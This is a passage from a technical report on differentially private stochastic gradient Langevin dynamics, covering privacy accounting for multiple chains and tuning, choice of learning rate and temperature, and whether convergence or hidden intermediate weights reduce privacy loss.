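Samples that require further training add to the privacy loss, because each additional step uses the private data again. Knolle and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their method cannot draw more posterior samples once it has exhausted the privacy budget. A user therefore has to decide before training starts how many samples to collect.

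Independent chains from different starting points explore the posterior better than one chain, but each is a complete training run that adds to the privacy loss. Under the Gaussian formula, μ grows with the square root of the number of chains. Five chains with the example's settings give μ = 0.216 × √5 = 0.48 and ε ≈ 1.9. Basic composition would give ε = 5 × 0.79 = 3.95 and a δ five times as large. To keep the original ε, the user would have to divide the budget among the chains, for example by running each for a fifth as many steps.

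### Tuning on the same data

Trial runs also use the privacy budget, even if their models are never published, because their results determine the settings for the final model. Suppose a user tries 20 combinations of settings, each with about the same privacy loss as the example, and publishes the best model. Treating all 20 models as published gives a safe estimate of μ = 0.216 × √20 = 0.97 and ε ≈ 4.2, compared with ε ≈ 0.79 for the final run alone. This assumes that the models are compared on data that needs no protection. Measuring their accuracy on private records is another release and needs its own noise.

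The ε of 0.861 that Zhang and colleagues report covers one run with the final settings, which they chose after "careful hyperparameter tuning". MNIST is public, so the tuning put nobody's privacy at risk, but someone who repeated the procedure on medical records could not claim the same ε. DP-SGLD is particularly prone to this problem because C, η and B all affect σ, so the trial runs can differ greatly in privacy loss. One careless trial can add more privacy loss than all the others combined. With C = 2, a single run of the example has μ = 0.716, and its μ² is as large as that of 11 runs with C = 1 combined. Tuning on public or synthetic data avoids this privacy loss.

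## Choosing the learning rate and the noise

Someone planning a private training run usually starts with a target ε and chooses settings that meet it. In DP-SGD, the target determines σ, and the user can then change the learning rate η without affecting privacy. In DP-SGLD, σ depends on η and the temperature, so the target also limits η.

Suppose the target is ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵ for the earlier example, with n = 60,000, B = 256, C = 1, T = 1/2 and 15 epochs. We solve the accounting formulas in reverse order.

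The first step is to find μ by trying values in the conversion formula. At μ = 0.268, δ = Φ̄(3.597) − e · Φ̄(3.865) = 1.61 × 10⁻⁴ − 1.51 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁵.

Next, find σ. Since μ² = q²K(e^(1/σ²) − 1) and q²K = 0.0640,

e^(1/σ²) = 1 + 0.0718/0.0640 = 2.122, so 1/σ² = 0.752 and σ ≈ 1.15.

Finally, rearrange the formula for the equivalent noise multiplier:

η = 2TB²/(nC²σ²) = 65,536 × 0.752/60,000 ≈ 0.82.

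This answer relies on the Gaussian approximation, which can understate ε. At η = 0.82, the Rényi accountant gives an upper bound on ε of 1.17. To bring it down to 1, we had to lower η to about 0.68, which raises σ to 1.27. We would use η = 0.68 unless a numerical accountant certified a higher value.

The other settings shift the limit in predictable ways. Setting T = 1 doubles the permitted η, and halving C quadruples it. Training for longer lowers it, but by less than one might expect:

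| Epochs | Steps | σ | Largest η | Sum of learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3,516 | 1.15 | 0.82 | 2,890 |
| 30 | 7,031 | 1.50 | 0.49 | 3,420 |
| 60 | 14,063 | 2.01 | 0.27 | 3,800 |
| 240 | 56,250 | 3.84 | 0.074 | 4,170 |
| Small-step limit | | | | 4,310 |

The last column is the simulated time. For the same budget, many small steps give slightly more simulated time than a few large ones, but the simulated time never exceeds the limit, however many steps are used.

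### Published limits on the learning rate

Before privacy accountants were widely available, papers gave a condition on the learning rate that guaranteed privacy. The conditions from Wang et al. and Li et al. both assume that the noise variance equals the step size, which means T = 1/2. In this report's notation, both conditions are η ≤ constant × nε²/(C²K), ignoring logarithmic factors.

Wang and colleagues combine three older results. If one step has privacy loss ε₁ on its batch, random sampling reduces the loss to at most 2qε₁. Their composition theorem then gives a total of ε over K steps if 2qε₁ = ε/(2√(2K log(2/δ))). The older sufficient condition for the Gaussian mechanism, with sensitivity 2C, determines how much noise each step needs. Ordinary Langevin noise is large enough when

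η ≤ nε²/(128C²K · log(2.5K/δ) · log(2/δ)).

When we combined the three results, we got 256 instead of the published 128. The published constant therefore seems too small by a factor of two, but the bound is loose enough elsewhere to make up for this.

Their paper also proposes a learning rate proportional to 1/k, chosen so that the algorithm needs extra noise only for the first fraction α of the run, after which the Langevin noise is sufficient. For our example with ε = 1 and α = 1/2, the schedule is η_k = 0.93/k. The learning rates in the second half, where the algorithm is a true sampler, add up to only 0.93 × ln 2 ≈ 0.65, compared with the 2,890 that modern accounting allows for the whole run. Wang and colleagues knew about this problem and suggest using half of ε to draw one exact sample from the posterior and starting SGLD there, but nobody knows how to do that for a deep network.

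Li and colleagues replaced the composition theorem with the moments accountant. Their Theorem 4 covers a fixed learning rate, and a simplified version of its proof shows where the condition comes from. For one step, the logarithm of the moment of order p is at most about q²p²/σ². To get (ε, δ) over K steps, it is enough that

Kq²p²/σ² ≤ pε/2 and e^(−pε/2) ≤ δ.

The second inequality holds for p = 2 log(1/δ)/ε. Substituting this into the first gives q²K/σ² ≤ ε²/(4 log(1/δ)). At T = 1/2, 1/σ² = nηC²/B², so the batch size cancels and

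η ≤ nε²/(4C²K log(1/δ)).

Theorem 4 has this form with an unspecified constant c² in place of 4, and Li and colleagues use accounting software to find smaller constants. Their Theorem 3 lets the learning rate decay as k^(−1/3), the rate that minimises a bound on the sampler's error. Its main condition is

η_k < nε²k^(−1/3)/(c₂²C²K^(2/3) log(1/δ)).

Li and colleagues compare their result with the earlier result of Wang and colleagues, using n = 50,000, K = 10,000, ε = 0.1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and C = 1. They report a limit of 0.103 for their theorem and 1.54 × 10⁻⁶ for the earlier result. We get 1.48 × 10⁻⁶ from the formula of Wang and colleagues, and 1.54 × 10⁻⁶ if we leave out the factor 2.5 inside the logarithm. The limit of 0.103 implies c₂² ≈ 0.91.

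The two numbers are not quite comparable, because 0.103 applies only to the first step of a decaying schedule. We added the limits from the small-step rule, for which ε = 0.1 corresponds to μ ≈ 0.0325 and the learning rates may sum to nμ² ≈ 53:

| Rule | First step | Last step |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, fixed η | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Li and colleagues, Theorem 3 | 0.103 | 0.0048 |
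| Small-step rule, same decay | 0.076 | 0.0035 |
| Small-step rule, fixed η | 0.0053 | 0.0053 |

For a fixed learning rate, better accounting raises the limit by a factor of about 3,600. It also shows that the limit of 0.103 is slightly too high. By our calculation, a run at that limit has an ε of about 0.12 under add/remove adjacency.

### Conditions that come from the proof

Theorem 3 has two further conditions. They have nothing to do with the privacy budget and arise because the moments lemma from the original DP-SGD paper holds only for σ ≥ 1 and q < 1/(16σ). To turn these into conditions on η, substitute σ² = B²/(nηC²) = q²n/(ηC²):

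- σ ≥ 1 becomes η ≤ q²n/C².
- q < 1/(16σ) means σ² < 1/(256q²), which becomes η > 256q⁴n/C².

The 2017 preprint has different conditions:

| Requirement of the lemma | 2017 preprint | Our derivation | Preprint, example | Our derivation, example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ ≥ 1 | η ≤ n/C² | η ≤ q²n/C² | 60,000 | 1.09 |
| q < 1/(16σ) | η > q²n/(256C²) | η > 256q⁴n/C² | 0.0043 | 0.0051 |

The appendix sets η = n/(σ²C²), which omits the factor q², and then puts 256 in the denominator when it belongs in the numerator. The lower limits nearly agree in our example only by coincidence. The upper limits differ by a factor of about 55,000. The correct upper limit is close to the learning rates that people use, whereas Li and colleagues call the limit easy to satisfy because n/C² is usually far larger than the learning rate.

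The learning rate in the paper's MNIST experiment exceeds the correct limit for the first four steps. With q = 1/√n and C = 4, the limit is 1/16 = 0.0625, while the learning rate at step k is 0.1k^(−1/3). At the first step, σ is 0.79.

The ε of 0.10 that Li and colleagues report for this experiment is a more serious problem. We applied the Gaussian formula with 1/σ_k² = 1.6k^(−1/3) and found that the run reaches ε = 0.10 after fewer than 90 steps, about a third of an epoch. After n steps, the order of magnitude they describe as a common default, ε would be about 0.94. The approximation is rough for so few steps at low noise, but its error could hardly account for the difference between a third of an epoch and a full training run.

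The lemma also limits the order to p ≤ σ² ln(1/(qσ)), which excludes many ordinary runs. For our example at ε = 1, the proof needs p = 23, but the lemma covers only orders up to about 7. Theorem 4 therefore doesn't apply to the example, even though its σ and q are both in range.

Zhang and colleagues respond that their own analysis works at any learning rate, whereas violating the constraints in Theorem 3 invalidates that theorem's guarantee. Their first claim is correct and important, because a privacy accountant computes ε from σ, q and K, and no learning rate is too large for it. In our example, η = 2.4 gives σ = 0.67, well outside the range of the lemma, and the Rényi accountant still returns a valid bound of ε = 4.6. Violating the constraints does remove the theorem's guarantee, but it doesn't mean that the algorithm leaks, since under direct accounting a larger η only leads to a larger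 ε.

We therefore see no reason to use any of these conditions to set the learning rate today. Their shared form is still useful for planning because it shows that the permitted η grows with n and ε² and shrinks as C² and K increase.

*Differential Privacy Guarantees for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, by Ryffel, Bach and Pointcheval (2022), requires a constant step size of at most 1/(2β), where β is the largest curvature of the loss. This limit keeps the dynamics stable, so the authors can prove that the privacy loss levels off. The proof applies only to smooth, strongly convex losses, which rules out deep networks.

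### How far the sampler can travel

A smaller learning rate η makes each step more private and reduces the discretisation error. But as Wang and colleagues point out, the sampler then explores more slowly, and the privacy budget limits how many steps it can take.

In a direction where the average loss, including the prior's share, is approximately λw²/2, each step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. The whole run multiplies it by about exp(−λΣη), where Ση is the sum of the learning rates. The run therefore lasts λΣη relaxation times, and the influence of the starting point shrinks by a factor of e in each one.

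The small-step rule says that μ² ≈ C²Ση/(2nT). A fixed privacy budget therefore limits the run to

λΣη ≈ 2nTμ²λ/C² relaxation times.

In our example, with ε = 1, T = 1 and C = 1, this is 8,620λ. The table's third and fourth columns assume that the run starts from a fixed point. The last column is half the number of relaxation times, which follows from the correlation between successive samples.

| Curvature λ | Relaxation times | Starting offset that remains | Share of the correct variance reached | Roughly independent draws |
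|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 86 | none | 100% | 43 |
| 0.001 | 8.6 | 0.02% | 100% | 4 |
| 0.0001 | 0.86 | 42% | 82% | less than 1 |
| 0.00001 | 0.086 | 92% | 16% | less than 1 |

The sampler explores steep directions well but hardly moves along flat ones. The data determine the flat directions least, so a Bayesian method should show the most uncertainty there.

These figures are optimistic because they assume a quadratic loss, inactive clipping and a run of many small steps. The 15-epoch run at T = 1 completes only about two thirds as many relaxation times, or 58 at λ = 0.01. A real network also has separate regions of good weights, and crossing between them can take far longer than relaxing within one. Under replacement adjacency, μ doubles for the same run, so a target of ε = 1 allows a quarter as many relaxation times. The limit also assumes that the privacy accounting covers every weight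 vector, not just the last.

More data would help, because the average curvature λ does not grow with the number of records n. With ten times as many records, the chain can run for ten times as many relaxation times at the same ε.

A tight prior also helps, because it adds 1/(ns²) to the curvature in every direction. The prior that Zhang and colleagues used on MNIST, with s = 0.1, adds 0.0017, so every direction gets at least 14 relaxation times at T = 1. With s = 1, the prior adds only 0.000017, which guarantees only 0.14 relaxation times. A user with a wide prior can draw the starting weights from it. Directions that the data don't constrain then have the right distribution from the start (at T = 1), and only weakly constrained directions remain a problem.

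Reducing C eases the limit, since the number of relaxation times contains 1/C², but it brings no further benefit for sampling once C is below the typical gradient length and clipping shortens the gradients. Suppose every gradient has length G, larger than C. Clipping then weakens the drift by a factor C/G, so relaxation is slower and the effective temperature is TG/C. To keep the effective temperature at a chosen value T′, the user has to set T = T′C/G. The number of relaxation times is then 2nT′μ²λ/G², which doesn't depend on C.

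The limit also conflicts with the classical theory of SGLD. Welling and Teh required learning rates with an infinite sum, which makes μ infinite under the small-step rule at any fixed temperature and clipping norm. If the sum is finite, the sampler stops moving while its position still depends on where it started. No schedule can therefore satisfy both the convergence theorem and a fixed privacy budget under this accounting.

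Li and colleagues found the same conflict in their error bound. For a fixed learning rate, their bound on the mean squared error of a posterior average contains the terms

1/(Kη) + η².

The first term is the error from a run of limited length and the second is discretisation error. Their sum is smallest when η is proportional to K^(−1/3). But a fixed ε requires η proportional to 1/K, so Kη is constant and a longer run doesn't reduce the first term. In their units, that term is c²C² log(1/δ)/(nε²). For the decaying schedule, they find that ε² should grow like K^(2/9) for the best accuracy, so a run ten times longer needs an ε about 29% larger. Their bound assumes unbiased gradients, which clipping violates, but the first term would stay constant at fixed ε even without clipping.

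The limit also affects which weight vectors to keep. In our example with η = 0.6, the last 100 steps cover 60 units of simulated time, or 0.6 relaxation times in a direction with λ = 0.01. In that direction, these 100 vectors amount to less than one independent draw. The same number spread over the second half of training would approximate the posterior much better.

### Choosing the temperature

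Once ε, K, B and C are fixed, the accountant determines σ. The formula η = 2TB²/(nC²σ²) then fixes the ratio of η to T, so the user can choose either one. In our example at ε = 1, η is 1.64 times T by the Gaussian formula.

A higher temperature makes the weights move more, but a typical sample of them is worse. At equilibrium around a quadratic minimum, each direction adds T/2 to the objective U on average. If the data rather than the prior determine D of the directions, the average training loss of a sampled network is about TD/(2n) above its minimum. The table uses D = 30,000 and a 15-epoch run with σ = 1.15.

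| T | η | Relaxation times at λ = 0.01 | Excess loss per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 58 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 29 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 5.8 | 0.025 |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.58 | 0.0025 |

For comparison, guessing among ten classes has a loss of 2.30. At T = 0.01, the excess loss at equilibrium would be tiny, but the run is too short to reach equilibrium. At T = 1, the sampler moves quickly, but an η of 1.64 makes it unstable in any direction with curvature above 1.2. A user who wants T = 1 may therefore have to choose a smaller η than privacy requires. To keep the variance error near 5% when the largest curvature is 1, η should be about 0.1. Simulating the full time of 8,620 would then take about 86,000 steps, or 368 epochs, which the privacy budget would allow but which might take too much computation.

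Recent theory also suggests using a low temperature for large networks if accuracy is the goal. *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (Monzio Compagnoni, Stanghellini and colleagues, 2026) models DP-SGD as a stochastic differential equation, much as the Langevin diffusion describes SGLD. When no gradient is clipped, its bound on the final loss has a privacy term proportional to ηdC²σ²/B², where d is the number of weights. Substituting the formula for the temperature turns this term into 2Td/n times the ratio of two curvature constants, so it grows with Td/n, as our estimate does.

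They also derive the learning rate that minimises a bound on the gradient. For long runs it is

η* = √(f₀/(dL)) · εn/(CK),

where f₀ is the initial loss above the minimum and L is the largest curvature. Their noise multiplier is σ = q√(K log(1/δ))/ε. We put both into T = nησ²C²/(2B²), and n, K and B all cancel:

T* = C log(1/δ)/(2ε) · √(f₀/(dL)).

With C = 1, ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵, f₀ = 2.3, L = 1 and d = 100,000, this is about 0.03. The theory drops numerical constants, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful. Still, the estimate suggests that, for optimisation, the best temperature falls as the network grows and T = 1 adds far too much noise.

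We would start at T = 1 if the aim is to estimate posterior uncertainty and the network has fewer determined directions than the dataset has records. For a larger network, we would lower T and report the value.

### Decay schedules

Under the small-step rule, only the sum of the learning rates affects privacy, not the shape of the schedule. When σ is near 1, the shape matters too. Each step contributes e^(1/σ_k²) − 1, which grows more than proportionally with η_k, so a constant learning rate gives the lowest privacy loss for a given number of steps and a given sum.

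A moderate decay only slightly reduces the sum of the learning rates over all steps. If η falls linearly to zero over our 15-epoch run, ε = 1 allows a starting value of 1.48 and a sum of 2,600, compared with 2,890 for a constant rate. However, the Gaussian formula is less reliable at the starting σ of 0.86, so strict privacy accounting would give a lower starting rate and sum.

A decaying learning rate can start too high. For example, the k^(−1/3) schedule with a sum of 2,890 begins at η = 8.4, where σ is only 0.36. The first few steps would use up much of the privacy budget, and such large steps would probably make training diverge. Capping the learning rate at the start, or replacing k with k plus a few hundred, avoids both problems.

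Welling and Teh shrank the steps partly to make the batch noise negligible. DP-SGLD needs this less because clipping limits every gradient to length C, so the variance of the batch noise for one example averages at most C²/d per coordinate. We calculated from the update rule that the ratio of batch noise variance to Langevin noise variance is on average at most B/(dσ²). With B = 256, σ = 1.15 and d = 100,000 weights, this is 0.2%. The batch noise can still dominate in a few directions where the gradients vary a great deal, because the bound applies only to the average.

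The stronger reason to decay the learning rate is to reduce discretisation error. Large early steps bring the weights to a good region quickly, and small late steps make the retained samples more accurate. If the learning rate changes while the user is collecting samples, each sample should be weighted by its learning rate η_k, as Li and colleagues do in their averages, because η_k is the amount of simulated time the sample represents.

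Convergence theorems for DP-SGD give little guidance on these choices. *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Methods* (Mukherjee and Liu, 2025) proves convergence for learning rates that decay like k^(−ν), with ν strictly between 1/2 and 1. This range excludes the k^(−1/3) schedule, but the result concerns convergence to a point where the gradient vanishes. The proof requires the total noise variance on the weights to stay finite, and in DP-SGLD that variance is proportional to Ση, which grows without limit for these schedules. The analysis also holds the noise multiplier constant for infinitely many steps, so the total privacy loss also grows without limit.

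We would use a constant learning rate by default and reduce it once before collecting samples. This keeps the privacy accounting easy because the run has only two values of σ.

### When DP-SGD is simpler

DP-SGD is easier if the user wants one accurate network and does not need posterior samples, because changing the learning rate or the optimiser does not affect ε.

DP-SGD still needs a new learning rate when the privacy target changes. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues show that its best rate is proportional to ε. In DP-SGLD at a fixed temperature, the small-step rule makes η proportional to μ², and hence roughly to ε², so a stricter target slows the sampler more sharply. In our example, tightening the target from ε = 1 to 0.5 lowered the permitted η from 0.82 to 0.30. Adaptive methods need less retuning. The best learning rate for DP-SignSGD, a simplified relative of Adam that uses only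 the sign of each noisy gradient coordinate, is nearly independent of ε. But adaptive methods have no single temperature, so someone who needs Langevin samples cannot use them.

Their experiments also show that a poorly tuned learning rate can distort a comparison. In logistic regressions on two text datasets, DP-SGD appeared much worse than the adaptive methods at small ε, but only because the grid omitted the best learning rate. With a larger grid, it matched them. Zhang and colleagues report that DP-SGLD performed best in the DP-SGD family on MNIST, but they used η = 0.6 for DP-SGLD and 0.25 for all the DP-SGD runs. The difference in learning rate could explain at least part of that advantage.

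A user who does want posterior samples can still set the parameters in the order that suits DP-SGD, first fixing ε, δ, B, C and K, then getting σ from a numerical accountant, choosing T, and computing η from the formula. If that η is too large for stable sampling, the user can reduce it and let σ rise, which only improves privacy. If λΣη is below about 10 in directions that matter for the predictions, the run will not produce several independent posterior samples, and the user needs more data, a larger ε or a higher temperature.

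## Whether convergence or hidden intermediate weights reduce the privacy loss

The accounting so far adds up the privacy loss of every step, but this total may be too high for two reasons. First, a converged chain returns a draw from the posterior, which may be private however many steps the chain took. Second, the total assumes that the attacker sees all K weight vectors, whereas users often publish only the last one. Both arguments hold for some simple models, but neither currently gives a smaller ε for a deep network.

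### How close to the posterior a chain must get

The convergence argument requires a private posterior and a chain that is close enough to it. A chain within distance t of a private posterior has the same ε, but its δ is larger by (1 + e^ε)t. In *Differential privacy guarantees of Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms*, Bertazzi, Johnston and colleagues measure t in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

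The gap adds to δ, so it must be about as small as δ. At ε = 1, a gap t that adds no more than 10⁻⁵ to δ must satisfy t ≤ 10⁻⁵/3.72 ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. No convergence test can confirm this, because the whole discrepancy could lie in an event that occurs in about three runs out of a million, which 100,000 independent chains would probably miss. The condition must also hold for every possible dataset, including those the user never trains on.

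Theory doesn't fill this gap for non-convex problems. Heller and Fetaya cite a bound in which the number of steps is proportional to e^{32LR²} · d/t², where d is the number of weights, L is the largest curvature of the negative log-density, and R is the radius of the region outside which the target is well behaved. With LR² = 1, d = 100,000 and the t above, this is about 10³⁰ steps. The bound is even larger for a real posterior, because the curvature grows with the number of records. If the average loss has curvature 1 and n = 60,000, then L = 60,000, and even R = 0.1 gives a factor of e^{19,200}.

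Other convergence bounds for SGLD use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Heller and Fetaya point out that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in Wasserstein distance and still have no outcomes in common. Suppose training on D rounds every weight to an even multiple of 10⁻⁶, and training on D′ rounds the same weights to an odd multiple. Anyone could then tell with certainty which dataset was used from the last digit of a weight, even though the weights hardly differ.

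The posterior itself may also not be private, in which case better convergence makes privacy worse. Bertazzi and colleagues prove that if a sampler is (ε, δ₁)-private and the posterior is not (ε, δ₂)-private for some larger δ₂, then the total variation distance between them exceeds (δ₂ − δ₁)/(1 + e^ε) for some dataset. For example, if the posterior is not (1, 0.1)-private, a (1, 10⁻⁵)-private sampler must be at least 0.027 away from it for some dataset. As explained earlier, nobody has a useful privacy bound for the posterior of an ordinary deep network. Nobody has one for the unknown distribution that a clipped chain approaches, either.

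As a chain gets longer, the average of its predictions over many samples approaches a fixed number and loses the randomness that protected a single draw. Bertazzi and colleagues therefore add separate noise to such averages. Step-by-step accounting doesn't need this noise because it covers every weight vector. *Differentially Private Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Heikkilä, Jälkö and colleagues, 2019) also avoids relying on convergence. Its sampler gets its privacy from the random decision to accept or reject each proposed move.

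### Heller and Fetaya's counterexample

Heller and Fetaya proved that an SGLD chain can be much less private before it converges than the posterior it approaches. For any ε and ε′, however small the first and large the second, and any δ below 0.5, they construct a problem in which one posterior draw is (ε, δ)-private but the output of SGLD after a certain number of steps is not (ε′, δ)-private. This holds even when the attacker sees only that one output and none of the intermediate weights.

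The model is a regression with a single weight θ:

y = θx + noise, with noise variance 1/β and prior θ ~ N(0, 1/α).

In the first dataset, all n records are (x_h, c·x_h), so they lie on a line with slope c. The second dataset differs only in one record, (x_h/2, c·x_h/2), which is on the same line but closer to the origin. Both posteriors are therefore centred very near c.

The chains start near zero, far from c. Each record's gradient is proportional to x²(c − θ), and the altered record pulls θ towards c with only a quarter of the usual strength, so the second chain falls slightly behind the first. This lag is small compared with c, but the random spread of the chains shrinks so quickly that for a while the lag is much larger than the spread. Eventually both chains reach c and the lag almost disappears.

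We worked out a small version with n = 10,000, c = 100,000 and α = β = x_h = 1. It uses very small steps and full batches, and both chains start from a draw from the prior. We measure time in relaxation times.

| Relaxation times | Distance between the means | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.76 | 0.37 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.021 | 26 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.010 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.00075 | 0.010 | 0.075 |

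For this pair of datasets, the ratio in the last column is the μ of Gaussian differential privacy. At δ = 0.001, ε is about 0.14 at the end but more than 400 after four relaxation times.

In Heller and Fetaya's example with 17,864,389 records, one posterior draw is (0.5, 0.001)-private, but SGLD after 48 epochs is not (38, 0.001)-private. In general, their upper bound on the posterior's ε is proportional to c²/n³ and their lower bound for SGLD is proportional to c²/n², so the gap grows with the size of the dataset. Their proof uses batches of one record in a fixed shuffled order, and they expect this choice to make no essential difference.

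One weakness of the example is that every record's slope y/x must lie close to c, the number the regression is supposed to estimate. An added preliminary stage therefore estimates the slope privately, discards records far from it and checks that enough remain. If the whole procedure ends with an exact draw from the posterior, it is (5ε, 2δ)-private. If SGLD replaces the exact draw, no single ε holds for all dataset sizes when δ is below 1/6.

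The theorem shows that a private target distribution is not enough to make SGLD private, but it doesn't apply to clipped training. The example needs very large gradients, since c grows like n^1.5. In our small version, the first gradient is about 100,000 for an ordinary record and 25,000 for the altered one. Clipping at C = 1 reduces both to 1, so the two chains move identically until θ comes within 4 of c. The lag that revealed which dataset was used never builds up, and the step-by-step bound holds throughout.

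### How later steps hide earlier ones

The hidden-state assumption is that the attacker sees only the final weights. Suppose one person's record enters the first batch and no later one. In the running example (n = 60,000, B = 256, C = 1, η = 0.6 and T = 1/2), three things then determine how much the final weights reveal:

1. The record moves the weights by at most ηC/B = 0.00234. The noise in that step has standard deviation 0.00316, so μ = 0.74.
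2. All later steps use the same data in both runs. If the loss is convex with largest curvature L, and η is at most 2/L, a gradient step never moves two weight vectors further apart. If the loss is strongly convex, with curvature at least m in every direction, and η is at most 1/L, each step multiplies the gap by at most 1 − ηm.
3. Every step adds fresh noise, which can hide part of the remaining gap. Hiding a gap a under noise of standard deviation s adds a²/s² to μ². If j steps each hide an equal share of a gap z, the total is j(z/j)²/s² = z²/(js²).

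With 100 steps' noise, μ therefore falls from 0.74 to 0.074 even without any contraction. Contraction makes it fall much faster.

When a record takes part repeatedly, new differences appear while old ones fade, so the total can level off. A quadratic loss with curvature λ shows this balance exactly. Suppose training uses full batches and small steps, and one person shifts every gradient by the same amount, C/n. Solving for the mean and variance of the final weights gives

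μ² = C²/(nTλ) · tanh(λΣη/2).

For short runs this equals the small-step rule, C²Ση/(2nT). For long runs it stops growing at C²/(nTλ). The table applies the formula to the example with Ση = 2,110 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The small-step rule, which covers all the weight vectors, gives μ = 0.188 and ε = 0.68 in every row.

| Curvature λ | Relaxation times | μ, final weights only | ε, final weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
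| 0.1 | 211 | 0.018 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 21 | 0.058 | 0.19 |
| 0.0017 | 3.5 | 0.137 | 0.48 |
| 0.000017 | 0.035 | 0.188 | 0.68 |

The smallest curvature is the relevant one, because a person's gradient may point in the flattest direction. In the last two rows, λ is the curvature from a Gaussian prior alone, with standard deviation 0.1 or 1. A wide prior gives almost no benefit in a run of this length.

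Chourasia, Ye and Shokri (2021), in *Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent*, proved that the privacy loss of full-batch gradient descent with Langevin noise levels off for every smooth, strongly convex loss function with bounded gradient differences between neighbouring datasets. The proof tracks the Rényi privacy loss in continuous time and shows that it grows at a constant rate minus a term that increases with the privacy loss already accumulated, so the total approaches its limit exponentially fast. They also found a loss function and a pair of datasets that match the bound, so it can't be improved in general.

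In *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)* (2022), Ye and Shokri extended the result to batches from a shuffled dataset and to fixed-size random batches. Like the bound of Ryffel and colleagues, theirs still requires strong convexity.

### A bounded domain instead of strong convexity

Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, replaced strong convexity with ordinary convexity and a bounded domain. After each step, the algorithm moves the weights back to the nearest point of a convex set with diameter D, so two runs can never be more than D apart. The proof assumes this worst-case gap at some step before the end and ignores all earlier steps. Ordinary accounting covers the different data that the two runs use in the remaining steps, and the noise in those steps also hides the gap from the earlier steps.

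The resulting privacy loss grows as usual for about Dn/(Cη) steps and then stops growing. This is roughly the number of steps one person's gradient would need to push two runs a distance D apart. Altschuler and Talwar proved that the bound is tight up to a constant factor for a large range of settings.

In our example, the threshold is about 100,000 × D steps, while the whole run takes 3,516. A network with 100,000 weights of typical size 0.1 has a weight vector of length about 32, so a ball centred at zero must have a diameter D of at least 63 to contain it. The threshold is then about 6.3 million steps, or 27,000 epochs. Putting this threshold into the small-step rule gives a final level of μ² ≈ CD/(2T), which is μ ≈ 8 here and doesn't improve with more data. So this bound wouldn't help even if the network's loss were convex.

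Clipping creates another difficulty because the convex results get their bound on the gradients from the loss itself. *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (Chien and Li, 2024) explains that nobody has shown in general that a clipped gradient step on a convex loss still keeps two weight vectors from moving apart. By our reasoning, logistic regression is an exception, because clipping a record's gradient only limits the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output. That derivative still never decreases as the output grows, so the clipped loss remains convex.

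A user can apply this exception by taking a network trained on public data, freezing all but its last layer, and training that layer on private data as a logistic regression with a Gaussian prior, which makes the objective strongly convex. The table suggests how large the benefit might be, but its values are for a quadratic loss and are not a guarantee for logistic regression.

In *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives*, Watkins and Arora (2026) add one random linear term to the objective, run ordinary gradient descent and prove a privacy guarantee for the final weights only. The method requires a strongly convex generalised linear model, and it doesn't produce Langevin samples because it adds no noise during training.

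### Why non-convex losses are different

The second of the three steps above fails for deep networks. Near a ridge between two valleys of the loss, the curvature is negative, so gradient steps push nearby weight vectors apart. Suppose the curvature in that direction is −0.01 for the person whose record enters only the first batch. The gap between the weight vectors and the accumulated noise then grow by the same factor at every step. By our calculation, μ falls from 0.74 to about 0.081 and stays there however long training continues, whereas it would fall to zero with a convex loss.

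Cebere, Bellet and Papernot found similar behaviour in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024). When the batch was small relative to the noise, the privacy loss in their construction levelled off above zero but below the accountant's bound. Hiding the intermediate weights brought no benefit once the batch was large enough relative to the noise.

*It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) proved that no reduction in privacy loss holds for all loss functions. The proof constructs a loss function for a model with one weight. The weight's leading digits store a running total of the evidence for one dataset over the other, and its trailing digits contain the newest noisy gradient. At each step, the gradient function computes the evidence in the trailing digits, adds it to the total and erases those digits. The records in the batch share this update equally, so each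 record's gradient is small enough not to be clipped. The final weight then contains the total from all the steps, which is the best statistic for telling the datasets apart.

Annamalai also ran this algorithm 5,000 times on each of two neighbouring datasets. For proven values of ε between 1 and 10, the estimates from the final weight alone matched the proven values. The loss function is highly artificial, and Annamalai leaves open whether the privacy loss can be reduced for ordinary network loss functions.

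Attacks on ordinary networks give mixed evidence. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that existing attacks often demonstrate an ε within 30% of the proven one, and that nearly tight results exist even when the attacker sees only the final model. But according to Annamalai, the close matches for final models came from training without random batches, and attacks on training with random batches fell short of the proven ε. The true privacy loss may therefore be smaller than the proven one in the small-batch runs that most people use, or the attacks may be too weak.

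### Bounds without convexity

Three papers nevertheless prove that the privacy loss levels off without convexity: Chien and Li's, Bertazzi and colleagues', and Asoodeh and Diaz's *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge* (2023).

| Result | Condition on the loss | What confines the weights | Batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asoodeh and Diaz | neither convex nor smooth | bounded domain or regulariser | Poisson |
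| Chien and Li | gradient changes continuously | bounded domain | fixed-size random, or shuffled |
| Bertazzi and colleagues | bounded gradients | strongly convex penalty | fixed-size random |

These results don't contradict Annamalai's because, as Chien and Li point out, their proof applies only when the gradient changes continuously. Annamalai's loss rounds the weight, which makes the gradient jump. A network with the common ReLU activation also has a gradient that jumps, so it doesn't meet the condition. Chien and Li estimated the relevant constants for a small network but don't claim that networks satisfy the condition in general.

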